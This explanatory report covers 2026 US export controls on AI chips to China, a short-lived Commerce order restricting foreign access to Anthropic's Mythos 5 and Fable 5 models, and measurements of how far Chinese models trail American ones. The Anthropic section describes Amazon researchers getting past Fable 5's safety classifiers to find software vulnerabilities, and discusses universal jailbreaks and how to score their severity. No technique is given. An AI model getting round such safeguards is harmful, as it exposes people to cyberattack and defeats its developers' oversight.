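BIS set the conditions in January 2026, when it moved these chips to case-by-case review. Besides the cap on volume, sellers had to ensure enough chips for American customers, Newsday reports. The Chinese buyer had to have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product's performance and security (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)). Laboratory testing can confirm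 that a chip is no more powerful than the seller claims but not how the buyer will use it, and for that the rule relied partly on the buyer's own procedures.

Nvidia helped work out these terms. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials writing them that Trump "wants this to go fast", Freedom Bunker reports. Nvidia also consulted Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended buyers, about the proposed requirements, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). It is unclear whether their advice changed the requirements.

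The administration defended the sales by saying the chips were generations behind the latest technology (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026)). The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, and the cutoff for the OVERWATCH Act's ban falls between the two. Huang was already presenting Blackwell's successor, Rubin, in January 2026.

Compared with Chinese chips, however, the H200 looks much better. Feith told senators that it was "far beyond anything China can produce at scale" and that Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The case for selling depends on the H200 being worse than the chips American companies use, so that the sale doesn't give away their lead, and better than Huawei's, so that Chinese companies want it. Because it is better than Huawei's, each H200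 that reaches China also gives a developer there something it could not easily buy at home.

### The licence records

Brian Mast published Commerce's licensing records on November 19, 2026, under a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that lets a committee release them if secrecy would be against the national interest. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship about 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent. The chips were H200s and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. BIS had not necessarily refused the other requests.

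Tencent's approval was among the largest, at 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had approval for about as many, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy nearly 100,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* also reports approvals of 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

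Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. They accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Mast had said in February that he wanted "no Chinese military end-users" (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026)). Nvidia says that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a listed company may use its chips for shopping or video games. But the sponsors worry about where the computing power goes after the sale, which Nvidia's answer does not address.

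Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake. According to Freedom Bunker, *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at their addresses. Mast was less certain that BIS had approved sales through them. If it had, the conditions on buyers would not have ensured even that the companies were real.

Exporters do not always ship the chips they are licensed to sell. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Mathur found the orders he examined marked "not shipped". Nvidia said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which suggests that some shipped later, but the records do not show how many. When Michael McCaul obtained similar records for Huawei's suppliers in 2021, Commerce said that exporters used only about half of all licences (Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions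 in US tech licenses* (2021)).

Even so, the approvals were large. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of its total computing power. If each approved chip is worth at least one H100, delivering them all would have increased China's computing power by more than 40 per cent. This rough calculation explains why members objected to the approvals even though few chips had been delivered.

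The small number of deliveries is a problem for the dependence argument. Nvidia itself said the licences had attracted little interest. Feith suggests that Beijing may want its developers to use Huawei's chips, or that buyers may be waiting for Blackwells or already getting better chips by smuggling and renting. If Beijing is discouraging purchases, Washington cannot keep China dependent just by offering to sell. Huang could answer that the chip on offer is too old to attract buyers, but that would be a reason to sell China a better one, which hardly anyone in Congress would accept.

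### Two explanations of China's progress

Huang said in December 2025 that he shared concerns about selling AI chips to China but did not believe restrictions had slowed its progress. If he is right, the United States has given up sales without slowing China down. Supporters of controls blame that progress on evasion of the controls. Feith adds that Chinese executives complain about chip shortages and that brokers go to great lengths to smuggle chips, which he takes as signs "of a policy that is biting".

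Both explanations fit how close Chinese models are to American ones, but they imply different outcomes if the government closes the loopholes. If Chinese developers have kept up by getting American chips anyway, they should start to fall behind. If they can manage without those chips, the gap should stay about the same while Huawei's sales grow.

Huang's view is also hard to reconcile with the dependence argument. If Chinese developers do nearly as well without the best American chips, they don't depend on those chips much, and selling to them brings little leverage. He can avoid the contradiction by saying that they need good chips and can get them from Huawei, but then his case again depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

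Mast's concern was what China could do with many more chips, regardless of how close it had come to the United States with few. Nextgov reports that at a hearing in January 2026, members and witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States. Mast warned instead that if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely", China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race".

### Lobbying against the bills

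In late 2025, Nvidia and the White House both worked against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first refusal on chips. Nvidia said that none of those customers faced a shortage. Microsoft, which buys chips, supported the bill because it would have protected its access to them and made it easier to ship them to American-owned data centres in the Gulf (Business Standard's *White House urges Congress to block bill curbing Nvidia's China chip sales* (2025)).

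Huang lobbied in person. He met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2025, the day Bloomberg reported that Congress would drop the chip limits from the defence bill. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called the discussion healthy. John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away because he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source". In June 2026, Huang declined to testify at the committee's hearing on AI but had a private dinner with Republican senators, according to a statement by Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee published.

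Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that Trump's supporters opposed the OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 partly because they said it undermined the President's authority, but only two committee members voted against it.

ITI made a more technical objection. Flynn said that Congress "should not attempt to play BIS's role" by fixing chip limits in law for years, because it could not foresee how the technology would develop. He asked Congress to give BIS more staff and money instead, including a $215 million budget increase. A fixed limit can become outdated, but the sponsors want one because they do not trust BIS to use its discretion well, and a larger budget would not change that.

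On September 3, 2026, groups led by ITI asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. In a letter quoted by Roll Call, they repeated Flynn's objection to visible government control. They also opposed the MATCH Act on diplomatic grounds. ITI shares that bill's aim, and Flynn had told senators in June that allies should adopt matching controls on chipmaking machines, but ITI prefers to negotiate without threatening to impose American rules on allied companies. Anthropic did not join the industry campaign against the bills.

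### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia began to make concessions in November 2026, as the scandal over Megaspeed grew. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region now had to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to become official partners. Nvidia had also told customers that it would not sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

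On November 30, the day before Huang's interview with House members, Nvidia went further and accepted government limits on the types and quantities of chips that companies may export (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*). It also widened the tracking requirement beyond Southeast Asia and promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The tracking system covered just over 100,000 processors, far fewer than the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship to China. Nvidia did not say what would happen to customers that didn't comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

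Huang told senators on December 3 that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", KIOS reports. In his prepared testimony, he still argued that America wins when the world's AI runs on American chips, but he added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply (Freedom Bunker's *Watch Live* (2026)).

Nvidia gave up little by accepting limits on direct sales to China, because its revenue from Chinese data centres was already close to zero. Rented computing power matters more to its business. Nvidia had warned in July that the Remote Access Security Act could have a "material impact" on it (The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*), and it had spent recent months telling customers about the legal risks. On November 30 it said it would support legislation giving Commerce's new remote-access rules an explicit legal basis.

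## The 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner, even one from an allied country, use its two newest models. The department had been approving chip sales to Chinese companies. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Commerce relied on a law that Congress had written, but Congress took no part in the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

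### Two versions of one model

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair flaws before attackers found them. This scheme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). By early June it had about 200, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Mythos had by then found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity (InfoQ, 2026).

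On June 9 Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange as it happens. When a classifier detects a request that looks like hacking, Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

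The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test these safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic did not legally need that approval. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary government testing of advanced models, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing.

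### The order of June 12

*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) traces the order to a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on June 11. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that the administration had asked for the company's feedback.

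On Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to decide what to do. They and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then joined three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that the bypass was specific and carried much less risk than one that removed all the safeguards. The officials, who had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, felt they had "proof". But proof that the bypass worked would not have answered Amodei's argument, which was about how much risk it posed.

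The officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the problem.

Anthropic received Lutnick's is-informed letter at 5:21 that afternoon. He required an individual licence before Anthropic could export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). He included deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees in California lost access too. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

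Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. Spencer Fane estimates that the company had about 90 minutes to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone.

### The government's case

Commerce gave no official public explanation in the first week, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Its reasons are known from Lutnick's letter, which reporters obtained, and from officials' remarks. Lutnick wrote of an "unacceptable risk" that the models could be used by or diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

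Much of the argument for that view comes from Anthropic's own statements. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Anthropic also says that no developer can make safeguards perfect and that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. A foreign intelligence service has the staff and time to look for one.

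A control that covered only China might not stop such a service. Anthropic already prohibits use from inside China, but the service could try to get access through a company or individual elsewhere. That is a reason to restrict access worldwide, at least until officials know how serious the weakness is.

Shutting down a safe model would also have done less harm than leaving a dangerous one running, because Anthropic could switch the model back on a few weeks later, while nobody could undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. On this reasoning, the fact that researchers had found a way past the safeguards within days of the release was enough to justify the order, even if Amazon's finding was not disastrous in itself.

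This argument is a better case for taking Fable 5 offline than for the order Lutnick issued. The same bypass would have worked for an American criminal, whom the order left free to use the model. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, the control on foreigners became a general shutdown, which did deal with the problem. Officials had asked for a voluntary withdrawal only hours earlier, so they may have wanted a general shutdown, and export law gave them a quick way to press for one.

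### The replies from Anthropic and cybersecurity experts

Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

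The point about the standard is hard to answer. The Congressional Research Service cites a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If any narrow weakness justified a shutdown, every frontier model could be shut down. Commerce would need to show that this weakness was worse than the others or that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to need a stricter standard. The second is more plausible, given what Anthropic says about Mythos 5.

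Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Export controls could hardly keep this ability from China if a Chinese model already had it.

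These results come from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from them, though Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence with it. They cover only what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, not what a skilled attacker might have achieved by developing the bypass further. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

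The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic has since proposed one and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. An official worried about an intelligence service might give less weight to the effort required, because such a service can put in the effort.

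On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. According to the tech site BitsMinds, which counted 76 signatories, they complained that the order took the best models from defenders and did nothing to slow adversaries. If that is right, the order helped attackers by weakening defenders.

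The complaint is strongest for Mythos 5, because its users were mostly organisations looking for flaws to repair and Amazon's finding was about a different version. It is weaker for Fable 5, since attackers could have signed up for it like anyone else. Whether losing Fable 5 would have slowed them depends on how much more useful it was to them than the models still online.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

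Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Its co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick directly. Amodei kept to a hands-off role, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced friction.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Commerce dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

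He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, which came back first, had fewer safeguards, but Commerce knew who would be using it. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on its safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick wrote in a letter that day that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

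Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It said that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It promised to expand designated government partners' pre-release access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, including access to the safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, to provide staff and computing power for joint research with the government, and to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

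Some of these commitments extended what Anthropic already did, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The main change was that Commerce could now punish Anthropic for breaking them, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if it did so or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal. He was warmer in public, writing on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

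Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, though Anthropic's June 30 announcement largely settles the question. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had ended, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner. But it had restored access to Mythos 5 only for "a set of US organizations" and was still coordinating with the government on the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic said that day that access to both models was "now restored", without mentioning the foreign partners. Mythos 5 therefore stayed limited in practice after the controls ended, at least at first, and Anthropic had never meant it for the general public.

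### The reaction in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties said they had received no advance notice of the order, according to *Anthropicbråk blåser liv i kongressens AI-debatt*, Omni's Swedish summary of Politico's reporting. The week after the order, Politico interviewed about a dozen members for a report that Simple News Channel reposted as *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he had seen the press reports but nobody had briefed him on the details.

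Elizabeth Warren asked why Trump, if he thought that Anthropic needed export controls, did not control the chips that would let China "build their own version of Anthropic". The administration had restricted a model that Japanese and British customers used but had approved chip sales to companies on the Pentagon's own list of Chinese military companies, though it could reply that it was withholding the newest chips from China.

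Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked why the government let companies release such models "without testing". But the government had helped test Fable 5, so his question makes more sense as a complaint that the testing was voluntary and that no law specified what should follow from it.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, did not want to rely on private companies' judgement when the risk could "conceivably be catastrophic". He thought the episode might lead members to agree on a system for reviewing models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to how Commerce had acted, saying that decisions this important should depend on clear rules that would outlast any one administration, not on "a single directive issued at 5 pm on a Friday". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, accused the administration of picking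 winners and losers.

The most detailed response came on June 18 from two California Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. They sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which legal powers he had used and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies. They also asked for the factual basis for alleging a military-intelligence risk, the technical tests behind the decision and the names of the people who ran them.

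Several questions concerned the dispute over Amazon's finding. The members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. They asked when officials first told Anthropic of their concern and whether they gave it a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who could restore access, by what criteria, and whether other developers should expect similar letters.

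They wanted answers by June 26, and Lutnick exempted the approved organisations that same day. It is unclear whether Commerce replied. The four had less power to insist on answers because none of them led the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose leaders can demand licensing information under ECRA. Lutnick's two later letters to Anthropic resolved the immediate problem but left the question of criteria open.

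Apart from Warren, the members quoted mostly asked whether the government should review models before release and who should set the rules. The reactions had little to do with a race against China.

### How far fear of China explains the order

Lutnick's mention of China in his letter is weaker evidence of his motives than it seems. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the regulation he used as section 744.22(b), which covers military-intelligence uses and users. To invoke it, he had to allege a risk of that kind. He might have written much the same letter if his real concern had been the safeguards and this regulation was the quickest legal tool available.

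A dispute over a South Korean company is better evidence that China mattered. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Kim (2026), *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*. Anthropic then added more organisations but took several days to name them, which led officials to consider export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. One of the additions was the South Korean company, a telecoms operator that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic revoked its access, and the administration held off on export controls.

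*Wired* later identified the operator as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The country's three major operators had all denied involvement before the name became public. Whatever the truth about SK Telecom's ties, officials were already considering export controls on Anthropic before Amazon's warning, partly because of China.

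Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a more serious claim, from one anonymous person familiar with the matter, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

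The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) later repeated the claim as fact without adding evidence. The group could have been SK Telecom, in which case the claim adds little to the story of the Korean dispute. If it was another group, the officials' silence is puzzling, because Anthropic was well placed to investigate misuse of its own model. The officials may have wanted to protect an intelligence source, but the claim remains weak evidence.

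The timing suggests that concern about the safeguards prompted the order. Officials held back from export controls after the Korean dispute but imposed them the day after Jassy's warning. In his public account, Sacks focused on the jailbreak and said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix it and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible. Commerce allowed Fable 5 back worldwide once Anthropic had a new classifier. If Chinese access had been the main concern, Commerce would probably have demanded stricter checks on customers' identities, but none of Anthropic's published commitments mentions these.

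Amazon had got past protections on Fable 5, but that does not explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which lacked many of those protections by design. Concern about who was using Mythos 5 is a better explanation. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before exempting a list of American institutions. Officials may also have included Mythos 5 because it and Fable 5 are versions of the same model.

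Distrust of Anthropic probably contributed too. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had lost confidence in how the company managed access. The administration and Anthropic had also been in a dispute since February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order.

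Most likely, Amazon's warning caused the order, and suspicion of China made officials more willing to use export controls and to include Mythos 5. Lutnick's stated worry was that Chinese intelligence would use the American model itself, whereas the sponsors of the chip bills worry that Chinese developers will build models as good as American ones. Lutnick's control would protect most if Chinese models were far behind. Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the simple flaws in Amazon's report, but that is much easier than matching Mythos 5 on the difficult ones.

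## How far Chinese models are behind

The sponsors of the chip bills and the officials who restricted Anthropic's models both assumed that the United States has a lead to protect. Most independent testers who measured that lead in 2026 found that the best Chinese models could do what the best American models had done four to eight months earlier. Some public leaderboards showed a smaller gap, but Chinese models were much weaker on the hardest hacking tasks.

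### Counting the months

To express the gap in months, testers score a Chinese model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They then find the first American model that did as well and count the months between the two release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the gap from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high to the newer model's release date.

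Several groups tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released just over six months earlier, on December 11, 2025. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a little over four months before GLM-5.2, on February 5, 2026.

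GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only in hacking. On PortBench, a private software-engineering test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. It would therefore be wrong to combine the two results and say that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and was six months behind.

Other comparisons give a smaller gap for the same model. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, yaroslavvb found that the model matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, which would put it at most two months behind.

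A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the newest American model is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier, scored 60. If an American company makes a sudden leap, the Chinese model still matches the same older American model, so its lag in months stays the same at first even though the gap in ability has grown.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai

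The estimate of about eight months comes from CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The test used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to these benchmarks before it had the results, and two of them used unpublished tasks that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on.

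To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from psychology called item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ and a task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of models and the difficulties of tasks by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty will solve it half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten.

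DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The gap varied widely between tests, which a single ability score doesn't show. On three sets of high-school competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, but those tests were too easy to show much of a lead. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on abstract puzzles, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and V4 Pro scored 32, although CAISI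 estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

DeepSeek's own results, by contrast, put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its report, and CAISI found larger gaps on several that DeepSeek had left out.

Some of the two months that China appeared to gain on the US between May and July, based on CAISI's later result for GLM-5.2, may come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 was better than V4 Pro at hacking, but the two models had nearly the same scores on most of the tests they shared. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44, and on a set of graduate-level science questions they scored 91 and 90. The scores that CAISI published for GLM-5.2 left out the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly.

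Poor set-up probably does not explain the Chinese models' lower scores. CAISI ran both models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommended, and it reproduced some of the developers' published results. For mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10 per cent. In earlier evaluations, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models (September 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) were behind the best American models.

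### Open models as a stand-in for Chinese ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times with random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous because the open model can count as level when it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch instead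 required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch also starts counting from a different date than CAISI does. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18, scored 153.5. Counting from GPT-5's release puts Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind, but Epoch counts from the last day before a better model appeared. If GPT-5 was still the best model the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the gap was only about five months, even under the stricter rule. CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four to six are therefore closer than they look.

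In early 2026 it was reasonable to use the lag of open-weight models as an estimate of the lag of Chinese models. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, scored well above OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b (140.8) and slightly above Alibaba's closed model Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.1). The estimate would be misleading if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American company released the best open one. Alibaba already sells its large Qwen 4 model only through an API, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

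### Hacking ability

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks ranged from ones that needed only some technical background to ones for people with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

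The higher figure comes from "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking, so V4 Pro was probably more than seven months behind on long attacks.

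AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it was bad at carrying out a long plan.

Both figures were lower than the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that open models might not match those jumps as quickly.

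Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5.

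The difference was larger on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result in the test is running any code the attacker likes on the target, which the American models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

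The institutes did not express this in months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was uncertain because it used only ExploitBench. Earlier in July, CAISI had reported that GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 was nearly three months older than Kimi K3, so if the two sets of scores are comparable, Kimi K3 was at least that far behind in writing exploits.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on October 16 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had found a shorter gap of four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the two groups used different tests, so the gap may not have widened.

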